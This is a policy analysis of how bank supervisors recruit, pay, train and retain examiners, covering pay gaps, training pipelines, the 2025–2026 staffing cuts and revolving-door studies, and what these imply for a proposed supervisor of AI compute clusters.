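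Research on pay in finance suggests that the gap is much larger for senior people. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef compared wages in finance with wages elsewhere in the private sector from 1909 to 2006, adjusting for education. The two were about equal until 1990. By 2006 finance workers earned 50 percent more on average, and top executives 250 percent more. In a 2009 version of the paper, they argued that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled people against such wages, and that this helped explain regulatory failures before the financial crisis.

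Philippon and Reshef measured pay in finance but not the skills of regulators' staff, so their explanation of the crisis is an inference. Their data are also twenty years old. About half of the increase in the average premium reflected greater risk to workers' earnings. An examiner with a secure job does not bear that risk and should not need compensation for it. On these figures, a supervisor in 2006 might have had to offer about 25 percent more than other industries, instead of 50 percent, to be as attractive as an average finance employer.

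### AI and data-center engineers

A compute supervisor would compete for people who build and secure large clusters. Three public bodies already hire technical staff to evaluate AI: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission's AI Office. They recruit from much the same pool, though none of them is a compute supervisor. The table compares their pay with salaries that Anthropic and Google advertised in the United States in 2025. It also includes the pay of a senior cloud engineer who runs the FDIC's own computer systems, taken from the FDIC's *Senior Cloud Solution Architect, CG-2210-14* (2026).

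| Employer and role | Salary | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, infrastructure and security engineers | About $300,000–$405,000 | Yes |
| Google, senior software engineers, including cloud infrastructure | About $166,000–$244,000, plus bonus | Yes |
| FDIC, senior cloud architect | $158,305–$257,500 | No |
| CAISI, technical staff | Up to about $197,000 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
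| EU AI Office, technology specialists (2025) | From about €4,000 a month, plus allowances | No |

The FDIC's salary range for a senior cloud engineer is very close to Google's, so the pay gap is almost entirely the bonus and stock that Google's employees also receive. AI laboratories pay more in salary alone. The bottom of Anthropic's range was more than $40,000 above the FDIC's cap and about $100,000 above the most that CAISI could pay. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose pay bands stop at about the same point as the General Schedule.

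The British institute partly solves this problem by adding a technical allowance to a civil service salary. At the top level, the allowance is larger than the salary, and the two total £145,000 (roughly $190,000). That is high for a British official but less than half of what a senior engineer at an American laboratory can earn before stock. Staff of the EU AI Office pay a European tax instead of national income tax, so their take-home pay is better than one would expect from their gross salary, but still far below a laboratory's.

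No public employer can offer stock. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that stock compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That is several times any salary in the table, though a few very large awards to researchers and executives probably raise the average, so a typical infrastructure engineer may receive much less.

Matching the industry's salaries would cost far less than matching its stock awards. For a compute supervisor with 100 engineers, raising salaries from the FDIC's cap to $400,000 would cost about $14 million a year, a small charge on an industry of this size. Matching an average stock award of $1.5 million would cost another $150 million. A legislature might well agree to the higher salaries, but it seems very unlikely to fund the stock awards.

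### Whether higher pay improves supervision

The argument for higher pay has three premises. Better pay attracts more skilled people, skilled people find more problems, and supervisors act on the problems they find. If any of these is false, higher pay may not improve supervision.

There is good experimental evidence that higher pay attracts more skilled applicants, though it comes from a very different job. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) studied a recruitment drive for community development workers in Mexico that offered 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored higher on intelligence tests, and it made those offered a job more likely to accept. Applicants at the better-paid sites were also no less motivated to serve the public, contrary to a common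 objection to high pay. It is unclear whether this holds for engineers choosing between a government salary and a large stock award.

Some people will accept lower pay for work they consider important. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the UK AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. But the institute offers frontier research, while much of an examiner's work is repetitive checking of someone else's records. It may therefore be harder to recruit examiners than researchers by appealing to a sense of mission.

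Job security used to be another attraction, but it has weakened. According to a recent FDIC job announcement, the agency will dismiss new hires at the end of their trial period unless it certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. In its budget, the OCC expected to lose a fifth of its staff in a single year. If public jobs become less secure, supervisors will have to pay more to attract the same people.

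The second premise, that skilled people find more problems, is plausible for banks and probably stronger for clusters, where someone who has never run a scheduler may not know which records to ask for. But hiring has limits. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that officials cannot gather the scattered and fast-changing knowledge needed to write good rules for a new technology. He cites other scholars' view that agencies without enough expertise turn to the industry for guidance. He opposes most technology-specific lawmaking, and his argument applies less to examination than to rules, since an examiner can inspect the technology directly. However, an engineer's knowledge of clusters will go out of date after a few years away from them, no matter how much the supervisor pays.

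The record of bank failures casts most doubt on the third premise. In a 2012 article for the Cato Institute, law professors M. Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung reviewed inspectors general's reports on the failures around 2008. In their reading, examiners usually identified the problems well before a bank failed but did too little about them. Examiners spent over 100,000 hours at Washington Mutual in the three years before its collapse, but the bank kept a rating of "fundamentally sound" until six days before it failed. Its supervisor did not formally track whether the bank had carried out the examiners' recommendations. At another failed bank, managers left key recommendations undone through several examination cycles.

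These reports cover only banks that failed, so they leave out most of the problems that examiners found and banks fixed. Examiners' lack of skill also played a part in some cases. The Treasury's inspector general wrote that examiners of IndyMac, which failed in 2008, "did not identify or sufficiently address the core weaknesses" until it was too late. Even so, the reports are strong evidence that finding a problem is often not enough. If a bank supervisor only raised salaries, its examiners might write better findings, but its managers might still fail to enforce them.

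A compute supervisor would start with no examiners who understood clusters. Without adequate pay it might not even find the problems, so pay would probably matter more to it than to the OCC, at least in its early years.

### Paying examiners by results

Henderson and Tung think examiners held back because of their incentives. An examiner who confronts a profitable bank has to persuade both her superiors and the bank's managers, and may have to defend herself before Congress or in court. If she says nothing and the bank fails, there are many other people to blame. Her salary is the same either way, and confronting the bank may hurt her chances of getting a job there later.

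One proposal would tie part of an examiner's pay to the market prices of the debt and shares of the bank she examines. She would receive "phantom" securities, which pay cash based on those prices but give her no ownership. Most of this pay would follow the price of the debt, which tends to fall when the bank takes on too much risk, because lenders lose money if the bank fails but gain nothing extra if a gamble succeeds. A smaller part would follow the share price, to discourage examiners from forbidding every risk.

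Suppose an examiner holds $8,000 of phantom debt and $2,000 of phantom shares, and the bank adopts a risky strategy that raises its share price by 10 percent and lowers the value of its debt by 5 percent. She gains $200 on the shares but loses $400 on the debt, so she has a reason to object. Each award would pay out after three to five years, and she would receive new ones regularly. The payout would exclude price movements that affected all banks.

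When a bank is near failure, market prices become a poor guide because the examiner knows more than the market does. The proposal therefore includes a separate bonus for closing a failing bank at the right time. A smaller eventual loss to the deposit insurance fund would mean a larger bonus. But the examiner could face a penalty if the fund lost nothing, since that would suggest she had closed the bank too early.

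One objection to the bonus is that money might displace examiners' wish to serve the public, an effect that experiments have found in other settings. The paper replies that examiners chosen for their public spirit did badly before 2008, and that agencies already pay bonuses. Another objection is that the chief executive affects a bank's value far more than any examiner does, so an examiner's pay would depend mostly on luck. The paper accepts this for a sound bank, where the examiner has little to do anyway, but argues that her influence is greatest when the bank is taking excessive risks. It also admits that nobody can know what a bank's failure would have cost if the examiner had closed it at a different time, so the bonus would have to rely on estimates.

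The scheme would work mainly at the largest banks, because most of the OCC's 961 banks are too small to have actively traded debt. Lenders to the largest banks may expect a government rescue, and the price of the debt would then understate the risk. An examiner whose award was about to pay out would also have a reason to delay a public enforcement action that might lower the price, although staggered awards reduce the amount at stake on any one date. Incentive pay has also caused trouble inside banks, where it can encourage risky behavior, as GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) notes.

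Henderson and Tung also understate how much supervisors had already linked pay to performance. The FDIC had done so since 1998, and all ten regulators in GAO's 2007 review based some raises on employees' performance ratings. But the differences were small. The SEC's merit raises ranged from zero to 4.41 percent, and most agencies with several rating levels put nearly everyone in one or two of them. Managers also based these ratings on their own view of an employee's work, not on what later happened to the banks.

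Henderson and Tung's proposal would be hard to transfer to a compute supervisor. They consider banking unusually suitable because market prices reflect the harm that supervisors are trying to prevent. The price of a cloud company's debt would hardly move if a customer trained a dangerous model on its machines, since the damage would fall mostly on other people. Paying examiners more when fewer incidents are reported would be worse, because it would reward them for not finding any. A compute supervisor could more safely base raises on whether examiners went back to check that the company had corrected the problems they found, a step that Washington Mutual's supervisor neglected.

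## How examiners are trained, and what happens when there are too few

Training a recruit to lead an examination takes about three years, so higher pay can bring a supervisor more recruits but cannot quickly give it more people able to lead examinations. A supervisor that stops hiring therefore runs short of experienced examiners several years later, when the decision is hard to reverse.

### How a recruit becomes a commissioned examiner

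Until recruits earn the commission that lets them lead examinations, they work under more experienced examiners.

Early in 2025 the FDIC advertised for recent graduates with good grades in accounting, finance, economics or a related subject. Applicants needed at least 24 semester hours of business-related courses, including six in accounting, though experience analyzing financial data could make up for missing courses. They also had to pass a 25-minute writing test, because examiners have to write up their findings. A computer science graduate with no such courses or experience would not have qualified.

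Trainees join examinations right away. They review the bank's data, interview its staff, draft parts of the report and attend meetings with managers. Between examinations they go through five core schools, which cover an introduction to examinations, financial analysis, asset and liability management, loan analysis, and examination management.

Trainees usually take the second of these, the Financial Institution Analysis School, after 8 to 10 months on the job. The FDIC assigns 64 hours of work before the class, a third of it analyzing a practice bank's data. During the two-week class, trainees receive senior examiners' completed review of a bank's loans and work out what it implies for the bank's earnings and capital. They rate the bank on the CAMELS scale and defend the ratings in writing and aloud. The course is mostly practice in judgment, since two trainees with the same figures can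 reach different ratings.

Trainees attend the last school after 30 to 42 months, according to an archived FDIC course description. By then they should have drafted every section of an examination report and run one practice examination as examiner-in-charge. They must also meet a series of benchmarks and pass a test called the Technical Examination.

Becoming a commissioned examiner takes about three years, according to *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2025), an annual review by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General. The office's estimate a year earlier was about four years. Trainees hired under the 2025 advertisement lose their jobs if they have no commission after 42 months. Those who succeed may receive a $10,000 bonus, according to the FDIC's recruitment page, *Financial Institution Specialist*. Bank Director reported that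 training each examiner costs the agency about $400,000, so the agency loses a large investment when a trainee resigns.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve also combine classes, supervised work and tests, but each runs its own program. OCC trainees must pass the Uniform Commission Examination to become national bank examiners. The Federal Reserve's examiners work for its twelve regional Reserve Banks, which train them under a common program set by the Board in Washington.

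A shortage of examiners can weaken their training. At the CFPB, managers who needed more qualified people may have pushed trainees through parts of the commissioning program before they were ready, according to an inspector general's report described in the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Watchdog* (2017). An agency that does this gets more commissioned examiners, but the commission becomes less reliable evidence of what they can do.

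### Specialists in information technology

Commissioned examiners are generalists, but some go on to specialize in areas such as trusts, capital markets, anti-money laundering or information technology (IT). The FDIC's *Examiner Training Programs*, an archived list of courses, includes an IT examination course and a program of continuing IT training. The agency classes its IT experts as intermediate or advanced, and the advanced ones examine the most complex banks.

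Becoming a specialist takes longer than earning a commission. *Certified Cyber Security Examiner (CCSE)*, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, describes a certificate that state bank supervisors offer in examining cybersecurity. Candidates with a background in ordinary bank examination need at least five years' experience as examiners and must have taken part in ten IT examinations. They also need 96 hours of advanced courses in the previous three years, at least half of them on technical security subjects such as ethical hacking. The conference may accept industry experience in place of the five years, case by case.

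Fifty-three percent of the FDIC's advanced IT specialists were eligible to retire in 2024, and the FDIC Office of Inspector General expected the share to reach 63 percent in 2028. Among intermediate specialists, the figures were 16 and 27 percent. Many FDIC employees keep working after they become eligible, so these percentages overstate how many will soon leave. But the advanced group is probably small. The inspector general had earlier projected that the group's eligible share would double in one year, from 31 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024, which is unlikely in a large group. A few retirements could therefore remove much of the agency's expertise on complex systems. The intermediate specialists are the obvious replacements, but they need time to gain experience at the largest banks.

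A compute supervisor would depend even more on such people, because its examinations would focus mainly on the technology. It would also need examiners who could test customer screening, much as bank examiners test controls against money laundering, which is the nearest equivalent. The FDIC Office of Inspector General was auditing whether the agency's examiners have the training and skills for that anti-money-laundering work, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026).

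### Why a hiring freeze takes years to show

Suppose an agency has 1,000 commissioned examiners. Seven percent leave each year, and the same number of trainees earn commissions. Training takes three and a half years and, for simplicity, nobody drops out. The agency then hires no one for two years.

| Years since the freeze began | What is happening | Commissioned examiners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hiring stops | 1,000 |
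| 2 | Hiring resumes at the old rate | 1,000 |
| 3.5 | The last trainees hired before the freeze earn commissions | 1,000 |
| 4.5 | No trainees are ready | 930 |
| 5.5 | The first trainees hired after the freeze earn commissions | 865 |

The number of commissioned examiners does not fall during the hiring freeze. It reaches its lowest point three and a half years after hiring resumes, when the agency may have a different head. If the agency hires at the old rate, it needs almost ten more years to make up half the loss. It could hire faster, but trainees learn by working beside commissioned examiners, and fewer examiners are left to teach them.

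The freeze does have some immediate effect, because commissioned examiners must take over the junior work that trainees would have done. Real agencies also lose trainees during training. FDIC examiners with two years of training had a turnover rate of 15.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other employees with two years' service, according to the 2024 edition of the FDIC Office of Inspector General's annual review. If 15.4 percent of every intake left before commissioning, the agency would have to hire about 118 people to get 100 commissioned examiners.

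The FDIC was already losing staff before the most recent freeze. Between January 2018 and January 2023, the division that examines banks' financial soundness lost nearly 200 more people than it hired, about 9 percent of its staff. Examiner resignations across the agency rose from 38 in 2020 to 100 in 2023.

If a new compute supervisor trained graduates the way the FDIC does, none of them could lead an examination for about three years, and the supervisor would have no commissioned examiners of its own to teach them. Its first examiners would have to come from elsewhere and already have most of the skills.

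### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump froze hiring across the federal government. The FDIC then withdrew more than 200 job offers to bank examiners, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). If those recruits had started that year and finished on time, they would have earned their commissions in about 2028. The administration also told agencies to plan on hiring only one person for every four who left. If the agency in the example above kept following that rule, its number of commissioned examiners would eventually shrink by about 5 percent a year.

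FDIC staff fell by 20 percent during 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's 2026 edition of the annual review. The departures were of three types:

| Type of departure in 2025 | Employees |
|---|---|
| Deferred resignation, a government-wide offer to employees who agreed to leave | 593 |
| Early retirement or a payment for leaving | 289 |
| Other separations, largely ordinary resignations and retirements | 481 |
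| Total | 1,363 |

Almost two-thirds of these people accepted an offer meant to reduce the workforce. Such offers are quicker and less painful than layoffs, but the agency has less control over who leaves. People who can retire or easily find another job have the most reason to accept, and they are often the most experienced. By March 2025, the head of the FDIC's bank examination division and the directors of its three largest regional offices were all due to retire within the year.

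More departures are likely. During 2025, 1,424 employees were eligible to retire, almost a quarter of the workforce. Another 797, or 17 percent of the staff remaining in mid-February, were eligible in 2026. By the spring of 2026 the agency had about 5,137 people, roughly 250 fewer than its staff had requested for that year.

The other federal bank supervisors are shrinking too. According to its budget, the OCC expected to lose a fifth of its staff in fiscal 2026. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. That division sets policy and oversees the work of the Reserve Banks, which employ most of the examiners, so the cut doesn't mean the Federal Reserve is losing 30 percent of its examiners.

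In a 2026 survey reported in *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026), 35 percent of bank leaders felt that the examiner at their latest examination was less experienced than those in previous years. Among banks whose main federal supervisor was the FDIC, the figure was 42 percent. These are the impressions of people under examination, who may mistake an unfamiliar examiner for an inexperienced one. The trainees lost to the hiring freeze would still have been in their first years, so the survey probably reflects the departure of senior staff, and the effect of the missing recruits is still to come.

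There is little independent evidence on how the cuts have affected examinations. In October 2024, the FDIC's inspector general began reviewing how the agency retains staff and replaces key people. She suspended the review the following June in the memorandum *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts* (2025). According to the senators' letter, it would resume once the FDIC was further along in its reorganization. The senators asked whether anyone in the administration had requested the suspension. In March 2026, the inspector general wrote that the full effect of the restructuring was still unknown and that her office planned to return to the subject.

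### The case for fewer examiners

The FDIC maintains that it has enough examiners to carry out every full-scope examination the law requires. It says it needs fewer examiners than it used to, mainly because it supervises fewer banks and has narrowed some of its examinations.

The first reason accounts for only a small part of the reduction. The number of banks the FDIC supervised fell by a few percent, from more than 2,800 in March 2025 to 2,738 at the end of the year, while its staff fell by a fifth. The comparison is rough, because the staff total includes many people who do not examine banks and the number of banks had been falling for years. Still, most of the reduction must come from doing less at each bank, examining banks less often, or working more efficiently.

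The FDIC planned fewer reviews of particular subjects and fewer examiners assigned to a single bank at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, which it supervises continuously. It also lengthened the interval between examinations for compliance with consumer law. Banks with up to $350 million in assets now generally go 66 to 78 months between these examinations, those with $350 million to $3 billion go 54 to 66 months, and larger ones go 24 to 36 months, according to the FDIC's revised manual (2025). Banks with poor ratings follow a different schedule.

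In September 2026, the three federal bank supervisors made more banks eligible for a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12, as a new housing law required. As many as 188 banks may qualify, according to *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). The rule doubled the size limit to $6 billion, but banks still need adequate capital and good ratings, according to *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* (Gayed, 2026). If all 188 banks moved to the longer cycle, examiners would conduct about 125 examinations a year instead of 188. That is a modest reduction for three agencies that together supervise more than 4,000 banks.

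Examiners also have less freedom to criticize. Under an OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, they may issue a "matter requiring attention" only for a violation of law or for a problem likely to materially harm a bank's capital, earnings, liquidity or asset quality. The FDIC is closing most of its open criticisms, according to the investment newsletter article *Most Open Bank Exam Criticisms Are Going Away. Small Banks Win* (Gayed, 2026).

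These changes could improve supervision if examiners had been spending much of their time on paperwork that had little to do with a bank's safety. A smaller staff that concentrates on serious risks might then find as many of them as a larger one did. But weak management often appears before financial damage. Under the new rule, an examiner could probably still have criticized Silicon Valley Bank for its exposure to interest rates, but would have found it harder to criticize a profitable bank for a poorly run risk department that had not yet led to a dangerous position.

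The changes also make the FDIC's assurance less informative. An agency can complete every required examination with fewer people if the law requires fewer examinations and the agency does less in each one. Whether supervision has weakened depends on which problems examiners now miss, and that may not become clear until the next downturn.

### Whether the number of examiners affects risk

Examiners give more attention to troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make it look as if examiners caused the trouble. Researchers need cases in which supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

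In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervisory staff in the savings and loan industry. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loans in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 people in its supervisory division moved with it, and rebuilding the staff took years. The rules stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

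Kandrac and Schlusche compared the savings and loans in this district with others elsewhere, before and after the move. Those that had lost their supervisors took more risk, growing faster and putting more money into risky real estate. More of them later failed, at a high cost to the deposit insurer.

This is the best evidence that losing supervisors can make financial firms more dangerous, but the circumstances were extreme. The office lost 77 percent of its supervisory staff almost at once, far more than the fifth that the FDIC lost in 2025. Many savings and loans were already insolvent or nearly so, and Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier investments. Their owners had little left to lose, and their depositors were insured. A well-capitalized bank today has less reason to gamble when its examiners leave. Texas also went through an oil boom and bust in those years, so it is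 harder to compare with other regions. And the office lost experience as well as staff numbers, so the study cannot separate their effects.

Emilio Bisetti studied a much milder change in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*. In 2006 the Federal Reserve stopped requiring most bank holding companies with $150 million to $500 million in assets to file the detailed quarterly reports its staff had used to monitor them remotely. Bisetti compared companies that no longer had to file with similar ones that still did. Reduced surveillance lowered the companies' market value relative to the book value of their assets by about 1 percent, and the market value of their shares relative to book equity by about 7 percent. He explains that shareholders had benefited from the Federal Reserve's monitoring of managers, and that the companies had to spend more on their own monitoring after it was reduced.

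Bisetti's result is surprising if one thinks of supervision purely as a cost to banks. It is less informative about the number of examiners, because examiners kept visiting the banks that these companies owned and the change was in reporting. The reports were also public, so investors lost information at the same time as the Federal Reserve, which may explain part of the fall in value. Bisetti also measured the value of supervision to shareholders, who can gain from risks that hurt depositors and the public.

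In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend studied how supervisors divide limited time, using records of the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors spent on individual banks. Their model assumes that supervisors assign a fixed total of hours where they expect the hours to do the most good. The paper uses the pattern of hours and what happened to the banks to estimate how much an additional hour reduces risk and how much weight supervisors give to banks of different sizes.

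They found that supervision significantly reduces risk, and that large banks need fewer supervisory hours per dollar of assets than small ones. Supervisors gave extra weight to large banks, especially after the 2008 crisis, when they moved hours from small banks to large ones. The shift raised average risk across all banks, because most banks are small and the small ones received less attention.

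Moving examiners to large banks may still have been sensible. Suppose one more week of an examiner's time cuts the chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points at a small bank but by only 0.01 points at a large one, whose failure would do a hundred times as much damage. The week prevents twenty times as much expected damage at the large bank, even though moving it there makes the average bank riskier. The average bank's risk can therefore be a poor measure of how well an agency uses its examiners.

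The study also estimated how much an extra hour of supervision would have been worth to the Federal Reserve at different times. The value was high around the financial crisis, when supervisors were short of time. By this measure, a staffing cut made in a calm year appears to do little harm until conditions worsen, and an agency that needs three years to train an examiner cannot then respond quickly. But the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about supervisors' goals, and they treat an hour of a new recruit's work as equal to an hour of a veteran's unless researchers can observe the difference.

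All three studies suggest that supervision makes a difference, and the first and third suggest that too little of it raises risk. None shows what happens when an agency loses a fifth of its staff and narrows its examinations at the same time. The effect probably depends on which examiners leave and which banks get less attention.

### What the reviews of the 2023 failures found

Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the clearest recent case in which a lack of staff harmed supervision. From 2020 on, 40 percent of the positions for examining the soundness of large banks in the FDIC's New York office were vacant or filled by temporary staff. Many of the temporary examiners had little experience with large banks, according to the FDIC's Office of Inspector General. The FDIC's chief risk officer concluded that vacancies and inadequate skills on the team assigned to Signature had slowed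 the discovery and reporting of the bank's weaknesses. In a separate review, the inspector general found that the agency was repeatedly late in sending its findings to the bank.

Yet the FDIC also failed to act on what it did know, and both reviews found that it could have escalated its concerns earlier. It had several opportunities to lower the bank's management rating, which might have lowered the overall rating and led the agency to consider enforcement action. An examiner who has already documented poor management can lower that rating without more staff.

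The FDIC's inspector general emphasized missed opportunities to act at First Republic Bank, which failed in May 2023 at an estimated cost of $15.6 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The bank counted as well capitalized throughout, so no rule forced the FDIC to step in. The inspector general acknowledged that earlier action might not have saved the bank, but said it might have made the bank less vulnerable or reduced the loss. The inspector general described similar inaction at Republic First Bank, a different and much smaller bank that failed in 2024. The FDIC knew about that bank's large unrealized bond losses, which were public information.

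The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. It also found that the bank still had 31 supervisory findings to correct when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. A team with many vacancies finishes its reports late, so the agency also acts late. Temporary examiners may not know a bank well enough to contradict its managers, so their apparent timidity may partly be inexperience. In these cases, more and better-trained examiners would also have made action more likely.

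Where examiners had clearly identified a problem, the remedy is mostly to change how the agency makes decisions. GAO found in 2024 that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its examiners' recommendations and, unlike other bank supervisors, held no meetings to ensure that a large bank's examination team was consulted before the agency decided whether to escalate. The FDIC could fix both without hiring more examiners. The inspector general has also recommended that supervisors consider fixed triggers for early action that do not depend on a bank's capital, so that a well-capitalized bank with obvious weaknesses does not avoid early action by default.

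## The revolving door between supervisors and banks

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a supervisor and the firms it supervises. Supervisors who come from banks know things that a graduate trainee needs years to learn, but they may also keep a banker's idea of reasonable risk. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2016) cites a survey of Dutch supervisors by Veltrop and De Haan, which found that those who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the industry, and that this hurt their performance on several supervisory tasks.

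People who leave supervision for jobs at banks take with them knowledge of how examiners work and friendships with former colleagues. Most of the research concerns these departures, because an examiner who hopes to work at a bank might treat it differently long before she leaves.

### Quid pro quo and regulatory schooling

Economists have two rival accounts of how the hope of a bank job affects supervisors. Under "quid pro quo," officials go easy on banks that might later hire them. Under "regulatory schooling," banks pay for officials' knowledge of the rules and of how supervisors enforce them. That knowledge is worth more when supervision is strict and complex, so officials who want a bank job have a reason to be tough.

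The quid pro quo and schooling accounts predict different patterns of hiring. If quid pro quo is common, few officials should leave for private jobs while their agency is punishing many banks, since they have done the banks no favors. If schooling is common, people should join an agency when enforcement is strict to learn the rules, and more officials than usual should leave then or soon afterwards, when banks most need their knowledge.

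Schooling can also do harm, because an official who makes a bank's duties needlessly complex creates demand for people who understand them without making the bank safer. A more favorable view of the revolving door is that the prospect of a later career in banking attracts able people who would not otherwise accept a supervisor's pay. This could be true under either account.

### Evidence from 34,000 résumés

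Ordinary labor surveys include too few bank supervisors to follow their careers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) therefore collected résumés from a large professional networking website for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They found 35,604 profiles of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking department. Removing duplicates left 34,064 people. They also built a comparison group of the same size from people who had worked at the same private firms but never for a bank supervisor.

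From 1988 to 2013, people tended to move into the agencies in bad times and out in good times. The net flow from private jobs into the agencies had a correlation of −0.6 with economic growth. Before the 2008 crisis, this was mostly because departures rose in booms. In a typical non-recession year of the 1990s, about 3.5 percent of the sample left an agency for a private job, while arrivals stayed at around 3 percent a year. After 2007 arrivals rose sharply, probably because the crisis and the laws that followed it gave supervisors more to do. Agencies also gained more staff in states and years with bank failures and bad loans, and fewer where banks were profitable.

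People moved between the agencies and private employers less often than the public debate might suggest. These moves, counting both directions, came to about 9 percent of the sample a year, while about 20 percent of the comparison group changed jobs each year.

To test the two accounts, Lucca and his coauthors counted the severest public enforcement actions that each federal agency took in each state and year. These were orders to stop an unsafe practice, mandatory restrictions on banks short of capital, and the suspension or termination of deposit insurance. They checked whether people were more likely to join or leave an agency when and where it took more of these actions. The comparison controlled for each person's fixed characteristics, and one version also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

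Both arrivals and departures rose with enforcement. The link with arrivals was about six times as strong, so agencies gained staff overall. Regulatory schooling predicts the rise in departures, whereas quid pro quo predicts a fall. The result therefore counts against quid pro quo, at least as the main reason for these moves.

The evidence for schooling is incomplete. A bank under an enforcement order needs people who know how to satisfy examiners, and will try to hire them whatever motives those people had in office. The pattern therefore supports the claim that strict supervision makes officials' knowledge more valuable, but it does not establish that officials make supervision stricter or more complicated for that reason. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and warn against treating it as conclusive.

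They also found that people were leaving the agencies sooner. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of 2008 starters. Both figures come from a straight line fitted to the data, and the line falls by 1.2 percentage points with each starting year. People with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others, a large difference given the median stay of six years. A trainee who leaves within three years usually hasn't yet earned her commission.

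### What résumés cannot show

A résumé lists employers, job titles and dates, but not which banks an examiner inspected, what she found or whether she softened a finding. Suppose 5 of every 100 departing examiners had done favors for their next employer, and the other 95 left because strict enforcement had made them valuable. Total departures would still rise with enforcement, so a study of total departures would not detect the five who had done favors.

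The sample also covers far more than bank examiners. About 60 percent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who do not work on supervision. A move to any private employer, bank or not, counted as a departure.

People who have retired are less likely to post a résumé, so the sample is smaller for earlier years. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing people who began their careers at about the same time, but they could not recover jobs left off résumés. Someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 may well have dropped it from a résumé posted 25 years later, while someone who spent a year there in 2008 probably kept it. Such omissions would make early recruits look more likely to stay than they were and exaggerate the fall in retention.

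### Studies of individual officials

Researchers have a better chance of detecting favors when they can match an official's decisions to her later employer. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) reviews several such studies, mostly of agencies other than bank supervisors. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited those patents less, a sign of lower quality. Tenekedjieva found that state insurance commissioners who later joined the private sector had been more lenient. But deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private jobs had been more aggressive in enforcement than others.

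The finding on SEC lawyers does not rule out leniency. The most able lawyers may be both the most aggressive and the most likely to receive job offers, yet still go a little easier than they would if they had no prospect of one. Separating ability from incentive requires studying what happens when the rules on leaving change. According to Duchin and Wang's review, Kalmenovitz and coauthors did this and found that SEC lawyers brought more enforcement actions once they became subject to stricter limits on their next job.

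Some limits on federal officials' later employment apply only to those whose base salary exceeds a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll data on 22 million employees from across the federal government and finds an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently give up a raise to avoid the limits. This is good evidence that officials care about private jobs, but payroll data cannot show whether they did anything improper to get one.

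Duchin and Wang studied the people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies run by people who had moved between government and business took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year and were more likely to issue complex rules. Both results fit the regulatory schooling hypothesis. However, agency heads are usually political appointees late in their careers. An examiner in her thirties has more to gain from pleasing a particular bank, and the public cannot see most of her decisions.

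### What happens at banks with former officials

Lim and his coauthors studied 448 listed US bank holding companies from 2001 to 2013. Of these, 157 had at least one director with a connection to a financial regulator. The researchers asked whether connected banks got more out of deposit insurance than they paid for. A bank that takes more risk keeps the profits if the risk pays off, while the insurer bears part of the loss if it does not. A supervisor can limit this by making the bank hold more capital as its assets become riskier. Two equations measure how well that works:

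change in leverage = a₀ + a₁ × change in asset risk

change in fair premium = b₀ + b₁ × change in asset risk

Leverage is the bank's debt divided by the value of its assets. The fair premium is the amount per dollar of the bank's debt that an insurer would have to charge to cover its expected losses. If supervisors and creditors exert any discipline, a₁ is negative, because the bank borrows less as its assets get riskier. If the discipline is complete, b₁ is zero or negative, because the bank adds enough capital to protect the insurer.

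For the same increase in risk, connected banks added less capital than unconnected ones, and so received a larger hidden subsidy. Lim and colleagues doubt that bribery explains this, since the effect was no stronger in states with more corruption. They also doubt that the directors were teaching banks how to get around supervisors. That expertise should work with any agency, but banks connected to the Federal Reserve gained only when it also supervised them. Lim and colleagues suggest that supervisors are unconsciously more lenient toward banks whose directors have ties to their agency.

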